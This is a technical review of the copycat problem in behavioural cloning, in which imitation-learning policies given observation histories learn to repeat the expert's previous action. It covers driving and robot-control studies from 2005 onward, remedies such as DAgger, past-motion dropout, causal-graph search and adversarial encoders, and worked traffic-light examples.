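# The copycat problem in behavioural cloning and the role of expert trajectory structure

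## Behavioural cloning and the copycat policy

Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning to train a machine to act. From records of an expert's observations and actions, a model learns to predict what the expert did from what the expert observed. The idea goes back to Widrow and Smith in 1964. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026) describes it as the main basis of large-scale robot control today.

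The copycat problem arises when the model receives past observations as well as the present one. Experts mostly keep doing what they were doing a moment ago. A model can therefore predict an expert's next action very accurately by inferring the previous action and repeating it, or by extending a recent trend, without using the parts of the scene the expert was responding to. Such a model scores very well on recorded data but can fail completely when it controls a car or a robot arm.

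### Demonstrations, policy and loss

A demonstration is a log of an expert doing the task. Usually a person steers the robot or vehicle with a joystick or similar device, and a computer records the observation oₜ (such as a camera image or the robot's joint positions) and the action aₜ that the person chose at each time step t. The expert can also be a program, such as a scripted controller or a previously trained policy (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*).

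A policy is a function π that takes an observation and returns an action. In current work it is usually a neural network with adjustable parameters θ, and the policy that comes out of training is the imitator. For actions that vary continuously, such as a steering angle, training typically looks for the parameters that minimise the mean squared difference between the imitator's action and the expert's over the N recorded steps:

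L(θ) = (1/N) Σₜ (π(oₜ; θ) − aₜ)²

For a choice among a few actions, such as brake or throttle, the usual loss is −log π(aₜ | oₜ; θ), which is large when the imitator gives the expert's action a low probability.

Both losses measure how closely the imitator's actions match the expert's at each step of the expert's recordings, with no term for reaching the destination, avoiding a collision or picking up the object. Training also splits the recordings into observation-action pairs and shuffles them, as if the pairs were independent. Santana notes that this ignores the correlation between consecutive actions. An imitator can exploit that correlation only if its input contains information about earlier actions, which past observations provide.

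### Past frames and what they give away

A single camera frame leaves out much of what a driver needs. It shows a van ahead, but not its speed or the cars alongside. This is called partial observability, meaning that many different states of the world produce the same observation. For example, a still image of a van twenty metres ahead could show a van pulling away or one braking hard. A single-frame policy receives only oₜ, so it must respond the same way in both cases.

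The standard fix is to give the imitator a history of observations. The designer either stacks the last few frames into one input or uses a recurrent network that carries a running summary of them, so the imitator can infer the van's speed from its displacement between frames. An imitator that uses such a history is called a history policy. The practice is now routine. The survey *Physical AI* (2026), for example, writes the behavioural cloning loss with the history as the policy's input. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) summarises the conventional wisdom that a longer history should help, and that the only risk is a larger model overfitting a limited set of demonstrations.

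But the frames that reveal the van's speed also reveal the driver's last action. Suppose the driver can only brake or accelerate. If two consecutive frames recorded at a junction are identical, the van did not move, so the driver was braking. If the kerb and lane markings have moved towards the camera, the driver was accelerating. A network that receives oₜ₋₁ and oₜ can therefore compute aₜ₋₁ from the difference between them, even when past actions are not an input, and training will favour that computation if it lowers the loss.

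Withholding the most obvious signal may not prevent copying. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a study of drones that learn to fly by imitation, the imitator copied the last velocity command sent to the drone. When the designers withheld that command, the imitator used the measured velocity instead, which is close to the commanded one.

A copycat policy computes its next action from past actions alone. The simplest one repeats the previous action, so its action at step t is aₜ₋₁. A slightly more complex one extrapolates, for instance by continuing a steering movement at its current rate, which gives aₜ₋₁ + (aₜ₋₁ − aₜ₋₂). Copying is an easy function for a history policy to learn, though not the only one it can learn.

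### A hundred steps at a traffic light

Wen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a car that waits at a red light and moves off when the light turns green. Suppose a recording lasts 100 steps and begins with the car already stopped and the brake on. The light is red for the first 60 steps, and the expert brakes. At step 61 it turns green, and the expert presses the throttle from then on. The imitator is a pure copycat that repeats the previous action.

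| Steps | Light | Expert | Copycat on the recording | Copycat driving alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–60 | red | brake | brake | brake |
| 61 | green | throttle | brake (wrong) | brake (wrong) |
| 62–100 | green | throttle | throttle | brake (wrong) |

On the recording, the copycat matches the expert's action at 99 of 100 steps. Its only error, at step 61, does not lead to another, because the previous action in its input at step 62 is the expert's throttle. With brake coded as 0 and throttle as 1, its mean squared error is 0.01. An imitator that bases its actions on the light but misreads two frames in every hundred would be right 98 per cent of the time, so it would have a higher training loss than the copycat.

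On the road, no expert supplies the previous action, so the copycat repeats its own. It brakes at step 61. At step 62 its input shows a car that has not moved, so it brakes again, and it does the same at every later step, so the car never starts. The imitator that misreads two frames in a hundred would start within a step or two of the green light, though it would occasionally press the throttle on red. A pure copycat that starts out rolling will likewise never brake for the next red light.

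### Scoring recordings and scoring behaviour

The last two columns of the table correspond to two ways of testing a policy. Open-loop evaluation scores its predictions on recorded expert data, where the expert's actions have determined every input. In closed-loop evaluation the policy acts, its actions shape what it observes next, and the tester scores the outcome: arrivals, collisions, objects grasped. (Some robotics papers, Park and Levine's among them, use "open-loop" for something else, namely executing several predicted actions in a row without consulting new observations.)

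Open-loop testing persists because the alternative is slow and sometimes dangerous. Road tests can hurt people, and each trial on a robot arm takes minutes of attention and a manual reset. But the open-loop score is a weak substitute. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, found that two models with identical prediction error can differ dramatically in how well they drive, although a careful choice of validation data and metric made the score more informative. Seven years later, *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still treated the link between offline scores and driving on the road as an open question. For robot arms, *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) compared validation figures with 930 real trials. Its training curves show that for diffusion and flow-matching policies, two common kinds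 of generative model, the loss and the error of the resulting actions move in opposite directions. These studies concern prediction error in general, and copying is one extreme way for open-loop scores to diverge from actual performance.

Testing on held-out data does not detect copying. Engineers normally check for overfitting by training a model on part of the data and scoring it on the rest, where a model that has memorised its training examples does badly. But the held-out demonstrations come from the same expert, who waits at other red lights and starts at other green ones in the same long runs of identical actions, so the copycat scores about 99 per cent on those as well. It has learned a real regularity in the expert's behaviour, which holds on every recording and fails only when the expert is no longer the one acting.

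Wen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which giving the imitator past observations raised the likelihood it assigned to held-out expert actions but lowered its reward in the environment. A later paper, *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (Wen, Lin et al., 2021), describes how past observations also reduced squared error on both training and validation data while lowering reward.

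Park and Levine removed the possibility of overfitting. They wrote scripted experts for simulated robot-arm tasks, with smooth, randomised movements designed to resemble human ones, and generated demonstrations at up to 200,000 steps a second, so that the imitator always trained on fresh data. Policies that received the previous 24 states along with the current one had a lower loss and a lower action error, but could still perform worse at the task. Park and Levine name copying as one possible cause. The other is that a larger input has more ways to differ from the training data. Their experiment rules out overfitting but does not show which of these two explanations is correct.

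### Distribution shift and DAgger

Both explanations involve distribution shift, the difference between the situations in the demonstrations and those the imitator meets when it acts. In the usual account, a small error takes the imitator slightly off the expert's path, where it has fewer examples to go by, which makes the next error more likely. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give the worst case for this compounding in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. An imitator that errs with probability ε per step in the expert's situations can make as many as T²ε errors over T steps in its own. For the car at the light, ε is 0.01 and T is 100, so the bound is 100 errors in 100 steps, and 99 per cent accuracy in the expert's situations does not rule out an error at every step. The copycat makes 40 errors, one for each step after the light changes,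 and would have made 99 if the light had changed at step 2.

The copycat car, however, stands exactly where the expert stood, and only the frequency of each situation changes. The recording contains a green light seen from a standing car once, at step 61, while the imitator's own run contains nothing else from that step onwards. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) describes the underlying mistake as one of attribution, in which the imitator treats its own past actions as though they came from the expert. If the expert braked a moment ago, there was probably a reason to brake, but the imitator's own braking is no evidence about the road.

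Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The engineer trains an imitator on the demonstrations and lets it act. The expert then labels each situation the imitator visited with the correct action, and the engineer adds these labels to the data, retrains the imitator and repeats the process. At the traffic light, the first round would add forty frames of a stationary car facing a green light, all labelled "throttle", and repeating the last action would no longer be an easy way to get a low loss. If the expert can recover quickly from the imitator's mistakes, the guaranteed bound on errors grows in proportion to T instead of T². Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) still present DAgger as a prominent answer to distribution shift in their textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*. However, DAgger needs an expert on call throughout training, and as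 de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) point out in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, it may be impossible to put a human driver into the dangerous situations that a half-trained imitator creates. Much of the research on copying is therefore about remedies that need only the recordings.

### Four names

Wen and colleagues introduced the term "copycat problem" in 2020. "Inertia problem" comes from *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) and refers to cars that stop and then have trouble moving off again, which is the traffic-light case. Swamy and colleagues use "latching" to mean the imitator's repetition of an action, whether steering, braking or accelerating.

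"Causal confusion" is a broader term than "copycat problem". De Haan and colleagues apply it to any imitator that fails because it mistakes something that merely accompanies the expert's action for a cause of it. In their example, a dashboard lamp comes on when the driver brakes, and an imitator that can see the lamp learns to brake only when it is lit. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) characterise causally confused agents by low open-loop loss and poor closed-loop performance. This description also fits the copycat policy.

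Wen and colleagues (2021) list the copycat problem, the inertia problem and causal confusion as different names for one issue. That is too loose, because causal confusion also occurs when an imitator relies on an irrelevant part of a single image. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people look to guide an imitator's attention. It targets causal confusion within an image and reserves "copycat problem" for causal confusion over time, which its method does not address.

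## First reports that past observations harm imitators, 2005–2019

### A robot truck without memory

Muller, Ben and colleagues (2005) described copying in *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning*, more than a decade before any of these names appeared. They trained a small radio-controlled truck to steer around obstacles using only two cameras. During the winter of 2003–04, a person wearing video goggles drove it with a joystick through parks, back yards and construction sites at about two metres a second, while a computer recorded the images and the steering. The recordings yielded about 127,000 pairs of left and right images. A convolutional network took one pair at a time and returned a steering command.

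Muller and colleagues deliberately gave the network no memory of earlier images. They recognized that several successive frames would make nearby obstacles easier to pick out, because the camera would capture them from several positions as the robot moved. But successive frames also reveal the current rate of turn, which is an excellent predictor of the next steering angle because people steer smoothly, with long stable periods. The team argued that a network trained on several frames would therefore continue whatever turn it was already making, and the robot would drive in circles.

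How they collected data probably strengthened the pattern. They had the driver go straight whenever no obstacle was close and begin each turn at roughly the same distance from the obstacle. This made the driving consistent enough to learn from, but it also meant that a typical clip of 85 frames, just under six seconds, might contain only one or two steering changes.

With no history to copy from, the network's predictions looked poor. Muller and colleagues sorted steering angles into left, straight and right, and on test images the network disagreed with the driver 35.8 per cent of the time. Yet they judged that it would have failed to avoid only a few obstacles. Many disagreements were harmless, such as when the driver passed an obstacle on the left and the network chose the right, or when the driver started the turn a moment earlier. According to New York University, the success of the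 project, DAVE, contributed to the US government's decision to launch a larger programme on learning for ground robots in December 2004.

### Hiding the past during training

Thirteen years later, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) at Waymo, the self-driving car company, gave a network the car's past positions but hid them at random. They trained the network, described in *ChauffeurNet*, on about 26 million examples, equivalent to some 60 days of continuous driving. Its input was a set of top-down drawings showing the road map, traffic lights, planned route and other road users. One drawing showed the car's own positions over the previous eight seconds as a trail of dots. The network predicted the car's next ten positions, 0.2 seconds apart, and a separate controller turned them into steering and acceleration.

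The trail of dots marking the car's past positions makes it easy to extrapolate the car's next move. When an expert approaches a stop sign, the dots bunch together as the car slows, so a network can learn to stop based on the dots without using the sign. When the network drives, the dots record its own past motion and bunch together only if it is already slowing, so it never begins to slow and runs the stop sign.

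Bansal and colleagues' remedy, past-motion dropout, erases the car's trail of past positions in half of the training examples, leaving only the current one. The network then has to predict the car's motion from the rest of the scene, so it has to learn to respond to cues such as stop signs. But erasing the trail also removes useful information. In one example without the trail, the network cannot infer the car's speed, and its prediction for the next position spreads out along the road.

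Bansal and colleagues used the dropout in all five versions of the model they compared, so how much it helped is unknown. All five coped with stop signs and red lights in simulation, with 20 scenarios for each. The team also ran the final version through 20 scenarios with and without the stop sign drawn in, and the car behaved correctly every time, which is good evidence that it was responding to the sign. But that version was also trained with artificially disturbed trajectories and extra penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. The team had also removed recordings in which the car stood still for a long time, where repeating the last action works best.

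The version trained with only imitation and dropout drove poorly. It hit a parked car in about half of its trials and recovered from none of the 20 starts that placed it off-centre in its lane. The final version hit the parked car in 10 per cent of trials, although the simpler version had the lower prediction error on 10,000 recorded examples.

Dropout did poorly in later tests. Bansal and colleagues knew which input image held the past, but Wen and colleagues found in 2020 that the method worked poorly when information about the previous action was spread through whole past observations. In *Aero-VPA*, Yeonseok Lee tried it in 2026 on a drone flying through simulated forests. The drone's first policy had predicted the expert's velocity with a median error of 0.02 metres a second but failed all 60 test missions. To see which inputs the policy was using, Lee swapped them individually between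 recorded frames. Swapping the last command changed the output by a median of 0.85 metres a second, while swapping the image or goal changed it by 0.01. DAgger raised the success rate to 21.1 per cent. Further training with dropout on the drone's own state, modelled on ChauffeurNet, did not raise it further or stop the policy from copying its last command.

### A comparison with and without history

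In *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019) mainly tested whether a network drives better when it receives a top-down sketch of the vehicles and pedestrians around it along with the dashboard camera image. They also measured how a history affects the driving policy by drawing the car's own past positions on the sketch in one variation.

Wang and colleagues trained a network on 2.5 million frames from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with the game's navigation system as the expert. The network chose among nine actions, each combining left, straight or right with fast, slow or stop. They tested it at eight locations outside the training data, with ten runs at each. If the car got stuck or stood still for 30 seconds, the game's own driver took over, and they counted an intervention. In the table, perplexity measures how badly the network predicts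 the expert's actions on held-out recordings, so lower is better.

| Orientation of sketch | Past positions | Perplexity | Average distance between interventions | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of travel | no | 0.989 | 269 | 1.30 | 3.38 |
| Direction of travel | yes | 0.834 | 145 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| North at the top | no | 0.969 | 236 | 1.70 | 2.46 |
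| North at the top | yes | 0.853 | 97 | 2.56 | 6.60 |

With past positions, the network predicted the expert better but drove much worse. Collisions nearly doubled with one orientation and rose by a factor of 2.7 with the other. Results varied widely between runs (the 6.49 collisions had a spread of 5.72), but every driving measure got worse with both orientations.

Wang and colleagues also tried adding a road map to the sketch. This too shortened the distance between interventions, to 219 and 214, but it made perplexity very slightly worse. Evidently an extra input can harm driving without any copying. Only the position history improved prediction while making driving worse, as one would expect from a copycat.

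Wang and colleagues attributed the result to behavioural cloning, which they said tends to overfit to the expert's data distribution. Prediction improved on held-out recordings, so this is not overfitting in the usual sense. They still expected a history to help methods based on planning or reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error.

De Haan and colleagues reprinted these figures as strong evidence that the problem was common. They also wrote that history had led to worse results in all three of the papers described so far. This overstates the record, because only Wang and colleagues published a comparison. Muller and colleagues gave an argument but reported no test of a multi-frame network, and Bansal and colleagues never tested a network without dropout.

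### Cars that stop and do not restart

Codevilla and colleagues found a form of copying in a policy that received no past frames. Its input was a single camera image, a navigation command such as "take the next left", and the car's measured speed. The network needed the speed to judge whether to accelerate or brake. But speed also depends on the driver's recent actions, and a speed of zero usually means the driver has been holding the car still.

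Codevilla and colleagues worked in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator with traffic, pedestrians and changing weather. The expert was a program with access to the simulator's internal data, including the position of every car and pedestrian. It kept to 35 kilometres an hour on straight roads, slowed to about 15 for turns, and stopped when traffic required it. They recorded more than 400 hours of the expert's driving in one town, kept 100 hours after filtering, and trained most of their networks on 10 of those.

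To test the results, they created a benchmark called NoCrash. Each episode gives the car a destination and a time limit, and any collision above a fixed severity ends the episode as a failure. The benchmark has 25 routes at each of three traffic levels. The empty level has no other vehicles or pedestrians, the regular level has a moderate number, and the dense level has heavy traffic. The car drives in the training town and in a second town, in both familiar and new weather.

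Many cars stopped and never moved again, and Codevilla and colleagues traced this inertia problem to the data. The recordings contain ten steps a second, so a 30-second wait at a red light supplies about 300 examples of a stationary car with no throttle, followed by one in which the expert presses the pedal. A network trained on this data associates low speed with no acceleration, so once the car stops, it tends to stay stopped. Codevilla and colleagues counted an episode as an inertia failure if, when time ran out, the car had been stationary with no throttle for at least eight seconds.

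Their remedy was to train the network on a second task. An image module processes the camera picture and passes its output to two branches. The first branch combines that output with the measured speed to produce the driving controls. The second predicts the car's speed from the image module's output alone. Training adjusts the image module to reduce the errors of both branches. Predicting speed from a picture requires the module to detect cues such as free road ahead, bends and the state of traffic lights. The control branch can then use those cues and rely less on the measured speed.

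The table shows the percentage of NoCrash episodes completed by networks trained on 10 hours of data, with and without the speed-prediction task.

| Traffic | Training town and weather, without | Training town and weather, with | New town and weather, without | New town and weather, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 92 | 97 | 66 | 90 |
| Regular | 72 | 83 | 54 | 56 |
| Dense | 28 | 42 | 13 | 24 |

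The largest gain, 24 percentage points, was on empty roads in the new town and weather. In regular traffic under the same conditions, the gain was only two points, which is within the benchmark's variation between runs. In the training town with new weather, success on empty roads fell from 98 to 96 per cent.

The problem returned with more training data. On empty roads in the new town and weather, the network with speed prediction ran out of time in 4 per cent of episodes after training on 10 hours of data and in 42 per cent after 100 hours, while its success rate fell from 91 to 55 per cent. In regular traffic, timeouts rose from 6 to 28 per cent. Codevilla and colleagues explained that additional recordings mostly repeat common behaviour, so rare, instructive moments do not increase as fast. But the effect depended heavily on the conditions. In the training town and weather, timeouts on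 empty roads barely changed, and in the new town with familiar weather they fell from 13 to 8 per cent.

Results also depended on chance in training. Codevilla and colleagues compared two networks that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the training examples. One tended to run into other vehicles, while the other crashed less but often stopped when there was no hazard. Comparing only one or two trained networks can therefore make a remedy for stalling look better or worse than it is. Codevilla and colleagues wrote that speed prediction was not a final solution, because they still saw cars fail to restart.

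*TransFuser* (2022) uses a rule outside the network to get stalled cars moving again, without addressing why they stalled. If the car has not moved for 55 seconds, longer than a red light should last, it creeps forward at four metres a second for a second and a half, unless its laser scanner detects something directly in front. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) warns against treating stalling on its own, since a method that makes cars more willing to accelerate may also make them hit other vehicles.

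*Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes a network that also explicitly decides whether to stop or go, with a separate term in the training loss for that decision. On NoCrash, this almost eliminated timeouts, but a few cars still stalled, some at traffic lights. The concern persists in *CausalVAD* (2026), which includes tests that feed a driving planner false speed readings to see whether it follows them blindly.

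### Adding the previous action on purpose

Codevilla and colleagues interpreted the stalled cars as a case of causal confusion, citing an early version of de Haan and colleagues' work from a 2018 workshop. The full paper, published in 2019, divides what an imitator observes into causes, which influence the expert's action, and nuisance variables, which do not. The previous situation and the previous action affect both kinds of variable, so a nuisance variable can correlate strongly with the expert's actions in the recordings, but this correlation breaks down once the imitator takes over. Later authors disputed whether the fault is causal.

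De Haan and colleagues created the effect deliberately so that they could study it under controlled conditions. They trained two imitators on each of five standard tasks, using the same network design and demonstrations for both. The tasks were MountainCar, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. One imitator also received the expert's previous action, as an extra input number in MountainCar and Hopper and as a digit drawn in a corner of the screen in the games. This input was not labelled as the previous action. The other imitator received random noise in place of the extra number, or the unaltered game screen.

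Both imitators reached almost zero error on held-out expert data. The imitator that did not see the previous action approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations grew, while the one that did see it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or failed completely. In Pong, the imitator that saw the previous action predicted the expert's actions better but scored fewer points.

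In the Atari games, even the unaltered input contained two consecutive frames, so an imitator can still learn the task when it receives a short history. Imitators had trouble in these games when the previous action was displayed on the screen, where the network could read it directly.

### Why the recordings cannot settle the matter

De Haan and colleagues used MountainCar to show why nuisance variables can't be identified from the demonstrations alone. Two of the three inputs in their altered task are true causes of the expert's action, and the third is the previous action. They measured how much information, in bits, each input gives about the expert's next action. The two causes scored 0.377 and 0.707, and the previous action scored 0.654, so the nuisance variable was more informative than one of the real causes.

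A standard method of causal discovery uses a more careful test, which measures whether an input still provides information once the previous state and action are known. All three inputs scored below 0.03 bits on this test, so the method would have rejected the real causes along with the nuisance variable. The scores were low because the car's previous state and action almost completely determine its present state, so the present state adds almost no information. Many realistic tasks share this property.

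An intervention can settle whether a variable causes the expert's actions, because it sets the variable from outside and observes the result. In the dashboard lamp example, one could switch the lamp on by hand and see whether the driver brakes. De Haan and colleagues' method runs such experiments indirectly, through the imitator's actions.

### One network for every causal graph

The method begins by treating every possible answer as a candidate. With n input variables, each of which may or may not be a cause, there are 2ⁿ possible causal graphs. A list G of n zeros and ones represents each graph, with a one for every variable that the policy may use. A single network f covers them all:

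π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G])

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so a zero in G blanks out the corresponding variable in X. The network also receives G, so it can distinguish a blanked variable from one whose value is actually zero. Each training example comes with a randomly drawn G, and the network learns to predict the expert's action from the remaining variables. MountainCar has eight graphs, and the correct one keeps the two real causes and blanks the previous action.

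This training resembles dropout, and de Haan and colleagues ran the same network with every variable switched on as their dropout baseline. The baseline is less targeted than Bansal and colleagues' version, which erased only the car's past motion. De Haan and colleagues' learner had no information about where the previous action was, so training blanked every variable equally often.

The second stage chooses among the graphs, and de Haan and colleagues offered two ways of doing so. In the first, which they call policy execution, the imitator tries out graphs in the environment:

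1. Draw a graph G, favouring those that current estimates suggest are good.
2. Let the policy π_G act for one complete episode and record its total reward.
3. Fit a linear regression that estimates how much each variable adds to or subtracts from the reward.
4. Update the estimates, repeat, and finally keep the graph that they favour most.

The regression makes the search tractable. Hopper has 14 input variables, so there are 16,384 possible graphs, but the regression estimates only one weight for each variable, plus a constant. However, it assumes that each variable helps or harms independently of the others.

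The second way uses an expert. The imitator first acts with randomly drawn graphs to collect a set of situations. The expert then says what to do in those where the policies for different graphs disagree most. A policy that relies on the previous action and one that ignores it will often agree, so the expert's answers in ordinary situations would do little to distinguish the graphs. The answers are then used to score the graphs, again with a linear regression.

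Images required an additional step because a single pixel is not a meaningful variable. De Haan and colleagues trained another network, a variational autoencoder, to compress each game screen into a short list of numbers from which it could redraw the screen. They treated each number as a variable, using 30 for Pong and Enduro and 50 for UpNDown.

### Results of the search

Testing graphs in the environment identified the correct causes in both MountainCar and Hopper. After tens of episodes, the imitator performed almost as well as one that had never seen the previous action. Generative adversarial imitation learning, in which an imitator practises until its behaviour resembles the demonstrations, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well in Hopper. Dropout helped in both tasks but did clearly worse than testing graphs.

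The search recovered all the performance lost to the added digit in Pong and UpNDown, and a good part of it in Enduro. Dropout helped only in UpNDown. These results are relative to an imitator that used the same compressed images, because compression itself reduced performance somewhat. To check what the method had discarded in Pong, De Haan and colleagues replaced the variables it had labelled as nuisances with random values and redrew the screen. The digit changed or became unreadable, while the ball and paddles stayed where they were.

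Querying the expert worked in MountainCar and Hopper but not in the Atari games. In MountainCar and Hopper, the queries identified the correct causes and led to higher rewards than DAgger achieved with the same number of queries. DAgger needed hundreds of queries to reach a similar level in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper. De Haan and colleagues suspected that the queries failed in Atari because agreement with the expert is an imperfect guide to reward, which is also the weakness of the behavioural cloning loss.

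### What the graph method requires

The method depends on variables that each carry one kind of information. De Haan and colleagues tested this by mixing MountainCar's three inputs, so that each new input contained some of the previous action and some of the real causes. No choice of zeros and ones can remove the previous action from these mixed inputs without also removing something useful. With mixed inputs, the average reward was −145 after 30 trial episodes and −165 after 20 expert queries, compared with −137 and −140 for the unmixed inputs.

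This limitation is serious for the original copycat problem, because past frames mix useful information with the driver's last action. In their tests, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the input even though the task did not require it, so blanking it out did not hurt performance. They acknowledged that they had validated the method only in simplified, synthetic settings.

The number of variables is another obstacle. Wen and colleagues reported in 2020 that they could not run the method on two simulated robots with large observations, and *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* rejects it as too resource-intensive for driving. The method also needs either an environment in which the imitator can safely fail or an expert who can answer questions, so it does not work from recordings alone.

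Later researchers relaxed some of these requirements. According to *GABRIL*, OREO uses a network to group an image's pixels into objects and hides whole objects at random during training. This is a form of dropout and involves no search over graphs. Pfrommer and colleagues also intervened, but only on the system's starting state, which an engineer can usually set. Their method needs no expert queries, rewards or causal graph, and they proved that under certain assumptions it never hides a variable that influences the expert. It still requires separated variables, and they demonstrated it on two small control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and reaching for a target with a simple arm.

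## The problem is named and measured, 2020

De Haan and colleagues had searched for whichever input was misleading an imitator. In 2020, Wen and colleagues started with one suspected cause, the expert's previous action, and argued that it accounted for many reported cases of causal confusion. They pointed out that even de Haan and colleagues' experiments fit this pattern, because each one added the previous action to the input. Because they knew what to look for, they could measure copying directly and design a remedy that needs only the recordings.

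### Two conditions

Wen and colleagues hypothesised that imitators copy the expert's past actions when those actions are both strongly correlated over time and easy to recover from the imitator's observation history. In 2021, Wen and colleagues made the correlation condition more precise with an inequality that compares how often the expert changes action with the error of a good policy.

They tested the idea on six standard simulated robots. Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Humanoid and Walker2d have legs and must travel as fast as possible, while Reacher is an arm that must touch a randomly placed target. The experts were policies trained by reinforcement learning with access to the robot's full state. The imitators received only joint positions, without velocities or external forces, so a single observation showed a robot's pose but not how it was moving. The history policy received two consecutive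 observations, which supply the missing velocities but also reveal much about the action taken between them.

### Predicting each action from the nine before it

The test for copying uses no observations at all:

1. Let the expert perform the task and record its actions.
2. Let the trained imitator perform the task alone and record its actions.
3. For each set of recordings, train a small two-layer network to predict every action from the nine before it.
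4. Compare the two networks' mean squared errors on runs they were not trained on.

An imitator that mostly repeats or extrapolates its own actions will be easier to predict than the expert. The predictability ratio is the error in predicting the expert's actions divided by the error in predicting the imitator's, so a value above 1 means the imitator is more predictable. Wen and colleagues used the logarithm of this ratio, which is zero when the two are equally predictable.

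| Task | Error for expert | Error for history policy | Predictability ratio | Imitator's reward as % of expert's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.0981 | 0.0297 | 3.3 | 61 |
| Reacher | 0.0000146 | 0.0000032 | 4.6 | 16 |
| Walker2d | 0.0247 | 0.0046 | 5.4 | 24 |
| Hopper | 0.00860 | 0.00107 | 8.0 | 16 |
| Ant | 0.0691 | 0.0066 | 10.5 | 75 |
| Humanoid | 0.693 | 0.018 | 38.5 | 11 |

(Reacher's rewards are negative, so its percentage is the expert's average divided by the imitator's.)

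The imitator was more predictable than the expert in all six tasks, and its behaviour sometimes showed why. One Walker2d imitator kept its right knee extended when it should have bent it, and fell over. Some HalfCheetah imitators never started moving, much like the car at the green light.

Wen and colleagues repeated the test in 2021 with imitators that worked from camera images. The history policy was again more predictable than the expert in all three robot tasks they tried and in the CARLA driving simulator, but the ratios were smaller, from 1.4 in Hopper to 3.3 in Walker2d. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) found ratios below 1 for diffusion policies.

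A reviewer of Wen and colleagues' paper suggested another reason why imitators might be more predictable than experts. Suppose an expert's actions are noisy, so that it chooses 0.4 and 0.6 equally often in the same situation. An imitator trained on squared error will choose 0.5 every time. Its actions are then smoother and easier to predict than the expert's, even if it ignores the past.

To separate the two explanations, Wen and colleagues also trained a single-frame policy on the full state, including velocities. In Humanoid, its error on the test was 0.632, close to the expert's 0.693 and far above the history policy's 0.018, which suggests that the history caused the low error. But in HalfCheetah its error was 0.0332, almost as low as the history policy's, and in Reacher the two policies' errors were practically equal. Averaging could therefore explain most of the effect in those two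 tasks. The comparison is imperfect, though, because velocities can also reveal the last action, as they did for the drone in *Aero-VPA*.

### Excess predictability and lower reward

Wen and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the ratio against the imitator's share of the expert's reward and reported that more predictable imitators performed worse. The correlation in the published averages is weak, at about −0.3, and becomes slightly positive without Humanoid. Ant has the second-highest ratio but also the highest share of the expert's reward.

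Even a strong correlation across these six points would be weak evidence of causation. The tasks differ in the number of joints, in how rewards work and in how hard they are to learn from demonstrations. They also differ in the amount of data, from 1,000 recorded steps for Ant, HalfCheetah and Reacher to 200,000 for Humanoid. Any of these differences could affect both predictability and reward. Causation could also run the other way, since a robot that has failed to get moving may produce monotonous actions regardless of why it failed.

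A better comparison holds the task fixed. For *Regularized Behavior Cloning for Blocking the Leakage of Past Action Information* (2023), Seo, Hwang and colleagues trained history policies on four of these tasks, using seven amounts of data for each, from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Within every task, the policies that depended more on the expert's previous action scored lower. Differences between tasks cannot explain this result, but the amount of data could, because it may have changed both the copying and the score.

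Seo and colleagues also measured whether the imitator's action still depends on the expert's previous action once the expert's current action is known. They used this measure because they thought the predictability ratio did not capture the problem. A driver waiting at a red light acts correctly even though the action is perfectly predictable. When the light changes, for example, a copycat's output still reflects the old braking, which has no bearing on the right action.

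### An adversary that guesses the previous action

Wen and colleagues' remedy also separates these two kinds of information. It splits the policy into two networks. An encoder E turns the observation history into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a decoder F turns the embedding into an action. The decoder can learn to copy the previous action if the embedding contains it, so the aim is to train an encoder that leaves it out.

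This requires a third network, the adversary D, which is trained to predict the expert's previous action from the embedding. The encoder is trained to make that prediction less accurate. The encoder and decoder must also predict the expert's current action, so the encoder cannot discard all the information in its input.

The previous and current actions are usually the same, so an encoder that removed all information about the previous action would also remove most of what the decoder needs. Wen and colleagues solved this by giving the adversary the current action as an additional input, and called the result a target-conditioned adversary. Because this adversary can predict most previous actions without the embedding, the encoder's training objective improves only when it removes information about the previous action that the current action does not already supply.

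The traffic-light recording shows why this matters. The expert brakes for 60 steps and presses the throttle for 40, with brake coded as 0 and throttle as 1. Training minimises a total, which is the error in predicting the current action minus twice the adversary's error (Wen and colleagues used a weight of two). The table compares three possible embeddings. The second encodes the light's colour correctly except on two frames, one red and one green, neither at the moment of change.

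| Content of embedding | Error in current action | Total, adversary without current action | Total, adversary with current action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous action | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Colour of light, two mistakes | 0.02 | −0.04 | 0.0005 |
| Nothing | 0.24 | −0.24 | 0.22 |

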